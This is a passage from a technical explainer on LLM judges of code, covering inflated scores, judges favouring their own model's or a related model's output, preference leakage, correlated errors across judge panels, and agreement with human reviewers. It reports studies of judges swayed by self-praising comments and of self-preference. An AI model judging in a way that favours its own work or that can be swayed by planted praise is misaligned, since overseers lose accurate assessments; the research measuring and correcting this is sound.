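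Models with inflated scores wrote more comments, logging and error handling, so Faros tested whether these were the cause by adding them to failed patches without fixing the faulty logic. Neutral comments changed the average score by −0.009, and comments that praised the patch as correct and complete changed it by +0.003. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. Adding comments, logging and error handling together to 149 Python patches lowered the score by 0.05, mainly on checklist items about staying within scope. Faros concluded by elimination that the judge responds to the overall structure of the code, such as how a model divides up the logic and which abstractions it chooses.

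That conclusion is plausible but unproven. Two patches that pass no tests can still differ greatly in how close they come to working, and a harness can affect both that and the patch's style. Faros found that mechanical faults, such as a broken import, accounted for only about 1% of the high-scoring failures on SWE-bench Verified. But the tests may be wrong, given OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. If overly strict tests reject one model's correct patches more often than another's, the judge may have been right to score those patches highly.

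The result on comments directly contradicts Moon and colleagues, whose judges were easily swayed by a claim of correctness. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- **The question.** Moon's judges gave a single opinion on whether a program was correct. Faros's judge worked through specific requirements, and a boastful comment satisfies none of them. This seems the likeliest explanation.
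- **The judges.** Moon and colleagues mostly used models from 2024. Newer judges may be more sceptical, but Faros does not name the ones it used.
- **The code.** In a short contest program with every other comment deleted, one remark stands out much more than it would in a patch to a large repository.
- **The measure.** A small push can turn "incorrect" into "correct" when a judge is undecided, yet barely move an average score.

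Neither study varied these factors one at a time. Until a study does, teams that ask the judge one overall question, as most head-to-head comparisons do, should assume their situation is closer to Moon's than to Faros's.

Faros now treats score differences below 0.07, or about ten points of real success rate, as ties, and uses tasks with trustworthy tests to adjust close comparisons. It considers the choice between several patches for one task much less affected by the bias, because a model's style affects its good and bad patches alike. That argument works when the same model wrote all the patches. In a head-to-head comparison, every pair sets one model's style against the other's, so a judge's preference for one style could favor the same model on all 40 tasks. Swapping the order, adding sessions and hiding the names would not remove this bias.

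## Whether judges favour their own model's code

A judge seems most likely to favour its own model's style on every task. This bias is hard to measure, because a model that chooses its own code may be right. If Claude writes the better program on 60% of tasks, a perfect judge picks Claude's program 60% of the time, and Claude should do the same when it is the judge.

### Deserved and undeserved wins

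Suppose a judge compares its own model's programs with a rival's on 50 tasks, and on each task exactly one of the two programs passes the tests. Its own model's program passes on 30 tasks, and the judge picks it on 28 of them. The rival's program passes on the other 20, but the judge picks its own model's program on 8 of them.

The judge therefore picks its own program in 36 of the 50 comparisons (72%), although that program is better in only 30 (60%). Still, 28 of the 36 choices are correct, so most of the preference is warranted. The harmful rate is how often a judge picks its own output when that output is objectively worse, which here is 8 times out of 20, or 40%. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* so that a strong model would not look biased just because it often wins.

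Any judge makes mistakes, so the 40% should be compared with an outside judge's error rate on the same tasks. If the outside judge picks the wrong program on 4 of the 20 tasks, its error rate is 20%, and the first judge's excess is 20 points. That excess could arise because the judge favours its own model's work, or because it is bad at judging these tasks, all of which its model got wrong. A model that misread the specification when writing the program may misread it again when judging, and the wrong program would then look right to it whoever wrote it.

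Another control helps separate the two causes. The same judge compares the same right program with a third model's wrong program instead of its own. If it picks the wrong program on 7 of the 20 tasks, the excess due to authorship is only one task, or 5 percentage points.

Twenty tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion. The first judge erred on 8 of the 20, which gives a 95% interval of 22% to 61% for its error rate. Even if the outside judge's four errors are all among those eight, the two judges disagree on only four tasks, and a sign test gives p = 0.125.

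The cause of the errors matters less to someone who only wants to know which model won. The judge makes eight errors in favour of its own model and two against, so it reports a win rate of 72% instead of 60%, whether it favours its own model's style or repeats that model's misunderstandings. This is a good reason not to use a contestant's model as the judge, even if self-preference in the strict sense turns out to be small.

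### Tests with known answers

Much of the early work tested prose rather than code. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked models to pick out their own news summaries. GPT-4 did so 73.5% of the time without special training. Models trained to recognise their own summaries better also favoured them more, which suggests that recognition is part of the cause.

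Models that seem to recognise their own code may just be picking the longer program. Barkhordar and Thapa showed models two short programs and asked which one they had written. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 84% of the time when the other program was DeepSeek-V3's, but only 32% when it was GPT-5's. Most of the models tended to claim the longer program, and across 14 such pairings, a model's accuracy closely followed how often its own program was the longer one (r = 0.93).

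Chen and colleagues used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short Python functions from the MBPP+ benchmark, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that answered more accurately also judged more accurately, with a correlation of 0.90 between pass rate and judging accuracy on the Python tasks. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to. When only one of the two answers was correct and the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own, they were right 81% to 89% of the time on the Python and multiple-choice tasks.

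However, when a strong model was wrong, it tended to pick its own answer more often than a weak model did. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer on 86% of the relevant maths problems. The trend was weaker for code, but large models still picked their own failing programs roughly 50% to 75% of the time.

Those rates were measured without a control for difficulty. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated the tests and added the control described above, in which the same judge sees another model's equally wrong answer. On the Python functions, the 11 judges gave their own failing program an average of 33% of the vote, only about 4 points more than in the control. Across their reruns of four earlier studies, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

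Some excess remained, mostly in the larger models. On Python it was 10 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 9 for Llama-3.3-70B and 8 for Gemma-2-27B, and close to zero for the smallest model in each family. Qwen2.5-32B was an exception among the larger models, at half a point. Stronger models therefore still seem to favour their own failed work more, but the effect is perhaps 5 to 10 points, far below the raw rates.

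Much of the early evidence for self-preference disappears under the same method. GPT-4 gave its own worse news summaries 47% to 49% of the vote, and other models' worse summaries about 20 points more. The retest is fairly weak because it used only 59 summaries from one news collection and 104 from another, and GPT-5 decided which ones were worse.

The corrected figures call for caution for two reasons. Roytburg and colleagues' raw rate for Qwen2.5-72B on Python was 26%, at most about half the rate Chen and colleagues found. Scoring may explain some of this gap, because Chen and colleagues counted a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win, while Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probabilities the judge gave each vote. The control may also remove too much. If the replacement program comes from a related model with the same habits, a preference for those habits raises both figures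 and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

### Pairs of equal quality

The harmful rate is undefined when both programs pass their tests. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked at answers of about equal quality instead. Twenty models answered 100 short prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The measure was

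self-preference = share of pairs where it picks its own answer in both orders − share of outside pairs where it picks a designated answer in both orders

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no reliable bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, which is a self-preference of 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% of pairs, 23 points below its baseline of 42.2%.

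More capable models were no less biased. Of the thirteen models that could pick out a clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves by more than eight points, four favoured others by more than eight, and three fell in between. A team therefore can't assume that the best available model is also the fairest judge.

However, the baseline corrects for order effects but not for a judge's general liking for a certain style or length, which Yang and colleagues intended it to subtract. By their definition, each outside answer in a pair takes a turn as the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that writes long answers and likes long answers from anyone would still appear to favour itself.

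The scores also depend on the two models that decided which answers were equal, and those two agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66). If they overrated Claude's answers, the answers from other models that they rated equal were actually better, and Claude was right to choose them. Only three of the 100 prompts were coding tasks.

### What newer models do

The most recent large test comes from medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it.

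All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average. The gap was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.22 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 5. The gap for Opus could hardly have been larger, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average and Opus put itself above 99.4% of its competitors. A strong model has little room to overrate itself on this scale, so the gaps don't reliably show which judge is least biased.

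Removing the criteria from the rubric barely changed the effect, which was 1.26 positions without them and 1.22 with them. The effect also appeared in simulated consultations, where it was about half as large (0.53 to 0.62 positions).

Judges seem to favour code from another model by the same company nearly as much as their own. They ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. If the averages weight every judge and answer equally, the gap is about 1.4 positions for a model's own answers and 1.2 for its sibling's. In that case, asking Claude Sonnet to judge Claude Opus would remove very little of the bias.

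The judges may still have been right. A model whose standard for a good answer includes detailed sources will write answers that have them and rank such answers highly, and doctors might agree with its rankings. The planned physician review was incomplete when the paper appeared.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that removed differences in writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored their own and one another's choices out of seven. The wording was the same for every model, so only the choices differed. Seven of the ten gave their own choices a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 gave its own 4.9 and others' 3.8, but most of the other judges also scored Kimi's choices highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of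 each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average preference for a model's own choices was 0.003 points. This fits the idea that judges respond to a familiar way of writing, although choosing story elements is very different from programming.

### When the judge taught the contestant

A judge can also favour a model that learned from its outputs. Companies often train one model (the student) on text or code written by another (the teacher), and the student picks up some of the teacher's habits. If the teacher or a closely related model then acts as judge, it may favour the student's work because of those habits. The problem takes its name from *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

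In the study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and copies of two small models were trained on each set of answers. The three large models (the teachers) then judged contests between the small ones (the students). The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds its average win rate from the two teachers being compared, as a percentage of that average. If each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other's student 40%, the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%.

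With Mistral-7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. It was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect is not universal. It weakened as the relationship became more distant:

| How the judge was related to the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Judge had trained the model that wrote the data | 19.3% to 22.3% |
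| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second row, one model was trained on the judge's answers and another on that model's answers. Surprisingly, the extra generation barely weakened the judge's preference for the final model.

Style explains some of this, since the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits. Recognition does not explain it, because the judges could not pick out their own students' answers better than chance, though a trained classifier sorted answers among three students with 82% accuracy. Programming questions were among the more affected, and mathematics questions were the least affected.

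The effect is probably weaker in commercial coding models, because they train on a mixture of sources, and leakage grew with the share of the data that came from the teacher. But companies rarely disclose the sources of their training data, so a judge from a third company may have trained on one contestant's output, or the contestant on the judge's, without the person running the comparison knowing.

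### Cross-judging

In cross-judging, both contestants' models judge the same pairs of programs, so any real difference in quality affects both models' verdicts. Suppose model A picks its own code 62% of the time and model B picks A's code 50% of the time. The 12-point gap is the two models' combined self-preference, relative to each other.

Bias in either judge, or both, could produce the gap. A's code might deserve 50%, with judge A favouring its own code, or 62%, with judge B favouring its own. Averaging the two to get 56% is correct only if the biases are equal. The true figure could also lie outside this range. If both judges favour heavily commented code and A writes more comments, both figures are too high and the gap stays the same.

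Forty tasks are too few to detect a 12-point gap. The gap would amount to about five tasks, and even if the judges disagreed on only those five, the sign test would give p = 0.06. With 100 tasks, whether the test detects the gap depends on how often the judges disagree. A 12-point gap gives p = 0.01 if they disagree on 20 tasks and split 16–4, but p = 0.08 if they disagree on 40 and split 26–14.

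Barkhordar and Thapa used this design on about 250 short Python tasks and added an outside judge for each pair. The table shows how often each judge chose the first model's program.

| Pair | First model judges | Second model judges | Gap | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | 75.2% | 64.2% | 11.0 | 63.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.9% | 45.9% | 0.0 | 48.6% (DeepSeek-V3) |
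| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 | 66.3% | 61.6% | 4.7 | 72.9% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 | 70.9% | 71.8% | −0.9 | 70.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

Only the 11-point gap in the first row is statistically significant. It was just as large on tasks where both programs passed or both failed, so Claude was not simply better at spotting bugs. When only one program had a docstring (a built-in description of what a function does), Claude chose that program 84% of the time. It also favoured documented code when neither program was its own. On versions of the programs without comments or documentation, the gap shrank to 4.3 points and was no longer significant. Claude apparently favoured documentation, which its own code usually had.

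The third row shows why an outside judge does not settle whether models favour their own code. If Claude's 72.9% were correct, DeepSeek would be favouring its own code by 11 points and Gemini would be undervaluing its own by nearly 7. But Claude applied its usual preference for documentation, and Gemini's programs had more of it. An outside judge can show which of the two caused the gap only if its own preferences are neutral, and nobody can check that from the votes alone.

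In the last row, all three judges gave GPT-5 about 71%. Either GPT-5's programs were better or all three judges favoured the same irrelevant feature, and cross-judging cannot show which.

### Short answers and whole repositories

Almost none of this evidence concerns the kind of work usually judged in head-to-head comparisons. The code experiments of Chen, Roytburg, Barkhordar and their colleagues all used versions of the same benchmark of short Python functions. In Barkhordar and Thapa's version, the main models' solutions averaged 7 to 20 lines. The other studies covered news summaries, chat answers, medical advice and story elements. None of these studies measured whether a judge prefers its own model's change to a whole repository over a rival's.

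The closest test of this bias is Khullar and colleagues' test of GPT-5 on SWE-bench patches, but GPT-5 wrote all the patches, so the test could not show whether GPT-5 favours its own code over another model's.

Maman compared whole repositories using seven judges, two of them from the contestants' companies. The published votes are not broken down by judge, so readers cannot measure self-preference from them. But those two judges supplied 4 of the 14 verdicts on Codex 5.3 and Opus 4.6, and even if all four went to Codex, it still won 6–4 among the other five judges. Any self-preference by the two therefore did not decide the winner, though it may have changed the margin.

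The effect could be larger or smaller on bigger jobs. A new application leaves many more choices open than a 15-line function, so the code can reflect more of each model's habits and give a judge more to favour or mark down. A fix to an established codebase leaves fewer. Until someone measures the effect on such jobs, a team has no good basis for correcting its own result by the 11 points found for short functions, or by any other figure in these studies.

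### Remedies

**Outside judges.** Using a judge from another company is the most dependable remedy, even if that judge is somewhat weaker. The judge described earlier picks its own model's program on 28 of 30 tasks when that program is right and 8 of 20 when it is wrong. If that program were right on only 45% of tasks, the judge would report a 64% win rate for it and name the wrong winner. An outside judge that picked the right program just 65% of the time, whichever program that was, would report 48.5%. It would make more mistakes than the first judge but still name the right winner, because its mistakes would not favour either program. Its results would be closer to 50%, though, so it would need many more tasks to separate the contestants, and a judge that cannot follow the code at all is useless.

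If the contestants' models are the only judges available, it is better to use both than one, and to report their figures separately. Averaging the figures is unlikely to cancel out the two biases, because the size of the bias varies between judges, from 0.32 to 2.94 positions among the eight medical judges.

Hiding the models' names from the judges is worth doing, but most of the self-preference remains. On 200 of the medical questions, Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer. Self-preference was 1.15 positions with the names and 1.24 without them.

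Telling a judge outright that it wrote something biases its scores more. Chae and colleagues labelled some story choices "your own selection" and others "another language model", regardless of who had made them. Average scores were about 0.4 points out of seven higher with the "your own selection" label, and all ten judges shifted in that direction. A model may not recognise its own product name, which could explain why the two studies differ.

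The evidence that longer reasoning reduces self-preference is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that rates of harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned step by step before their verdicts, and fell furthest with models built for long reasoning. Those models were different from the original judges, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop. With their stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models favoured themselves more when they reasoned first. Yang and colleagues also saw slight increases in some cases. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate, but a team shouldn't rely on it to make a judge impartial when its own model is a contestant.

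Yang and colleagues also had judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority result. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% among four strongly biased models, but LongCat's fell by 70% and the other three improved much less. Ansari and colleagues found no benefit from a rubric, but their judges scored every answer against it and then ranked the answers freely, so they could disregard their own scores.

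**Correction with human labels.** Li and colleagues tested several remedies on chat answers that people had already judged, including answers from models that GPT-4 had helped to train. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred the model it had helped to train than the other model. The difference was 17.8 without any remedy, 18.3 with a warning in the prompt, 18.7 with paraphrased answers, and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3, the only large improvement.

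## Mistakes that different judges share

An outside judge has its own preferences and blind spots, so a team may want to ask several and take the majority verdict. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, but it can't catch a bug that they all miss.

### What another judge adds

Suppose nine judges each pick the better of two programs 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 95% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 75% of the time, the same as a single judge.

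Real panels fall in between. The earlier formula for repeated ratings by one model also gives the effective number of judges in a panel:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges, and r is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n judges with independent errors divides the variance by n, and correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)r. Nine judges with r = 0.5 therefore count as 9/5 = 1.8 independent judges. The effective number stays below 1/r, which is 2 here, however many judges the team adds.

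A bias that all the judges share does not average out at all. If every judge's liking for A's style adds 5 points to A's win rate in the 40-task example, a hundred such judges still add 5 points. The panel's expected squared error has two parts:

b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

Here b is the shared bias and σ² is the variance of one judge's remaining error. More judges shrink only the second part.

### How often models err alike

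Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

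Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. Sharing a company raised the agreement rate by 2.2 points, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model raised it by about 5.5. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because accurate models will agree on the true answer where the answer key is wrong. Still, a team that picks the best model from each of several companies can't assume that the models' errors are independent.

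Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the rate at which two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is about 0.4. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of its single choice. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

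Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for it. A judge from a third company may therefore still favour the contestant whose mistakes it shares.

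Newer models also fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), although the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. A small set of problems that every model fails may not show up in an average correlation. All 18 models tested on 63 hard programming-contest problems failed the same five.

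Models also share errors when they are judging instead of solving problems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, a task closer to head-to-head coding comparisons, the correlation was 0.44 and the effective number of judges was 2.0. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the sentence task made their errors more alike.

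Kohli warns that the correlation may be different for code review. If it were 0.4 among Maman's seven judges, together they would provide about as much information as two independent judges.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce shared mistakes. The correlation between two judges' errors was only 0.05 higher when they came from the same company, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model, on other tasks and with a different measure of error. Similarity seems to depend heavily on the task, so a team cannot rely on figures from another study.

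### Fourteen judges and 366 buggy programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied a panel of judges that mostly erred in the same direction. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found 86.5% to 95.4% of it valid, depending on the model.

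Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid items, so no vote among them could have caught those. Each method estimated what share of a model's feedback was valid, and the table shows how far each estimate was from the human figure.

| Method | Largest error, in points | Use of human labels |
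|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 | None |
| Majority vote | 14.8 | None |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 | None |
| Veto by any four judges, after the same repair | 2.8 | To choose the number four |
| Fitted correction | 1.2 | Labels for five models |

Majority voting failed partly because most judges were too lenient, but faulty data caused more of the error. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or did not match the feedback they were meant to judge. Repairing the data to bring that share down to 3.5% removed two thirds of the majority vote's error. The veto's results barely changed, so its large advantage over majority voting shrank to two points.

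The veto rejects an item if at least four of 14 votes are "invalid". This suits lenient judges, whose objections are more informative than their approvals. The rule still caught only 30.9% of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and it wrongly rejected 4.5% of valid feedback. These errors partly offset each other in the total. If a model writes 93 valid and 7 invalid items, the veto accepts about 89 of the valid ones and 5 of the invalid ones. That total of 94 is close to the true count of 93, although the veto identifies the invalid items poorly.

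The fitted correction estimates how lenient each judge is. It assumes that

share accepted = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − c)

where g is the true share of valid feedback, a is the share of valid items the judge accepts, and c is the share of invalid items it catches. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid items, catches 25% of invalid ones, and accepts 94% of a new model's feedback. Then g = (0.94 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75), or about 90%. Jain and colleagues fitted these quantities for all judges and models together, using the human labels to anchor them. Without any labels, the error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model brought it level with the veto.

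The last two rows of the table are not quite comparable. Jain and colleagues chose the veto threshold on the same labels they tested it on, which makes the veto look better than it would on new labels. The 1.2 appears to be an average over tests on one held-out model at a time, whereas the 2.8 is the worst of six. The correction also depends on a judge being equally lenient to every model, which is doubtful if judges favour their own model or similar ones.

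In a head-to-head comparison, a judge can't veto code by calling it invalid, but one judge's dissent can still send the pair to a human reviewer. A veto makes matters worse when judges are too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed hardware code. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

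### Adjusting ratings until the judges agree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI, try to correct judges without human labels by making them disagree less. Each judge's verdicts produce a separate set of Elo ratings, with the usual rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

Normally K is fixed and the result is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. In UDA, a small neural network sets K for each comparison and replaces the result with a value between 0 and 1. The network takes as input how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. These inputs help it discount self-preference. Training pulls every judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges' ordinary ratings.

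Ten models served as both contestants and judges. On 100 prompts with human preference labels, UDA reduced the typical spread between judges from 194 rating points to 71, and the judges' average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. However, the plain average of their unadjusted ratings correlated even better with the human ratings, at 0.89. A team that already has verdicts from all ten judges would therefore do better to average them. UDA might be useful for correcting a single judge when the team can't run the other nine.

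Agreement between judges is a risky target because it can rise while accuracy falls. In another experiment from the paper, Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs about the judge's own answer. The spread fell further, to 66 points, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, lower than with no adjustment. They call this result "false consensus".

Pulling judges towards their average cannot remove a bias they share. If three judges overrate a model by 10, 50 and 90 points, moving them all to the average leaves each rating 50 points too high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

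### When consensus deserves trust

The best argument for consensus is that many biases do differ between judges. In UDA's tests on another set of prompts, one judge overrated its own answers by 90% while another underrated its own by 38%, and errors like these partly cancel in an average. A panel also helps a team that doesn't know which judge is best. On Kohli's main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best judge (71.8%) and better than the average judge (67.5%). On the other two sentence datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, but nobody could have known which judge was best without the reference answers.

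*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear success for consensus. It used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". The 21 set-ups were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, yet none of them beat the majority vote. An expert checked 400 verdicts and overturned none of the 100 unanimous ones and 12 of the 300 on which the judges had split. But all 400 also matched the label used to generate the product text, so the judges' votes were not the only evidence for them.

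Unanimity was much less reliable in Kohli's study. All nine judges agreed on 319 items of the main dataset and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 high-confidence errors by a decision model, a cheaper kind of judge. Three language models judged the same items and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121 or so.

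The type of question probably explains much of the difference between these studies. Whether a product description mentions silver is a matter of fact, but people often disagree about whether one sentence implies another, so some of the "errors" in Kohli's study are minority opinions. Code review includes both types of question, so agreement among judges is probably more trustworthy on whether a function handles an empty list than on whether a change will be easy to maintain.

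### Choosing a panel and reading its verdicts

Accuracy should come before variety. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows why. If two judges have error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each have an error rate of 25% and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36, both are wrong 13% of the time. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this only to 11%, while lowering both error rates to 15% and keeping r at 0.36 reduces it to 7%. In tests of 15 open models on true and false claims, choosing the two models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and this share rose slightly when the tests used another way of reading the models' internal states.

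Using different models as judges still helps when they are about equally accurate. In *SynthAVE*, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Adding weak judges for variety is a mistake. When Chen combined models of unequal ability in groups of three, the majority vote on hard questions was on average 10 points less accurate than the best model in the group.

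Three judges are usually enough, because adding more helps little. With r = 0.4, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent judges, five to 1.9 and nine to 2.1. A sensible panel has three strong models of about equal ability, from companies whose models are not being compared. If one judge is known to be clearly better at the team's kind of task, it may do as well alone as a panel. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%.

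Each of the three judge models should compare the pair in both orders and vote for a program only if it chose that program both times. If all three vote for the same program, the team can accept the result provisionally. Any other outcome should go to a person if the pair matters. A split vote is a warning that the leading answer may be wrong. In *SynthAVE*, when no answer got half the votes, the answer with the most votes was right only 65% of the time.

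Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal errors they confidently share, so *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) also checked whether swapping the answers or rewording the rubric changed the verdicts. On pairs of chatbot answers, the majority of 17 judges contradicted the human preference 34% of the time. This fell to 19.5% in the half of the pairs that the paper's method rated safest, compared with 22.2% for the best simpler method tested. A team can do something similar by rejudging a few important pairs with a reworded rubric and sending any pair whose verdict changes to a person.

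*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence. That is reasonable if their errors are independent: when each judge is right 75% of the time, unanimous verdicts are right 96% of the time. But if all three always give the same verdict, right or wrong, on half of the pairs and judge the other half independently, the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Unanimous verdicts are then right only 82% of the time, which is not much better than a single judge.

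A person should therefore also read a random sample of the unanimous pairs, because reading only the split ones would never reveal a shared error. A small sample can expose a common error but can't rule one out. If the reader agrees with the panel on all ten pairs in a sample, the panel could still be wrong on up to about a quarter of the rest. If they agree on all thirty, the limit is about 10%.

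## How often model judges agree with human reviewers

Even a unanimous panel of model judges can be wrong, so the main evidence for trusting them comes from studies that compare their verdicts with those of human reviewers. In some studies a judge agrees with a reviewer as often as a second reviewer does, and in others it agrees barely more often than chance.

### Correcting agreement for chance

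Raw agreement can be high for a bad reason. If 95% of the changes in a sample are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, allows for chance in the same way as the CAPA measure of similarity between models:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

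In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, agents read early design proposals for open-source projects such as Linux and Kubernetes, then list the flaws they find and a fix for each. A grader checks the list against the points that the project's experts raised when they reviewed the proposal. To test the grading, two people independently checked 852 such points and gave the same answer on 89.6% of them.

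One reviewer gave the agents credit on 27.7% of the points and the other on 32.3%. If both had answered at random in those proportions, they would both have given credit 8.9% of the time (0.277 × 0.323) and both withheld it 48.9% of the time (0.723 × 0.677). Chance agreement is the sum of these, about 58%, so kappa is (0.896 − 0.579)/(1 − 0.579), or 0.75.

Kappa is simpler to calculate when a judge picks one of two programs and each position wins about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, so kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. On that basis, the often-cited 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench gives a kappa of 0.70, and the 81% agreement between two people gives 0.62.

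### Comparing judges with people fairly

A judge's agreement with human reviewers should be compared with how well the reviewers agree with each other. A kappa of 0.6 is excellent if two reviewers also reach 0.6 with each other, but poor if they reach 0.9. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common way of making this comparison overstates how well the judge does relative to people. Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one pooled label, such as the median, and measure the judge's agreement with that label. They then compare the result with how well individual people agree with one another. Pooling cancels many individual mistakes, so the pooled label is easier to agree with than one person's ratings.

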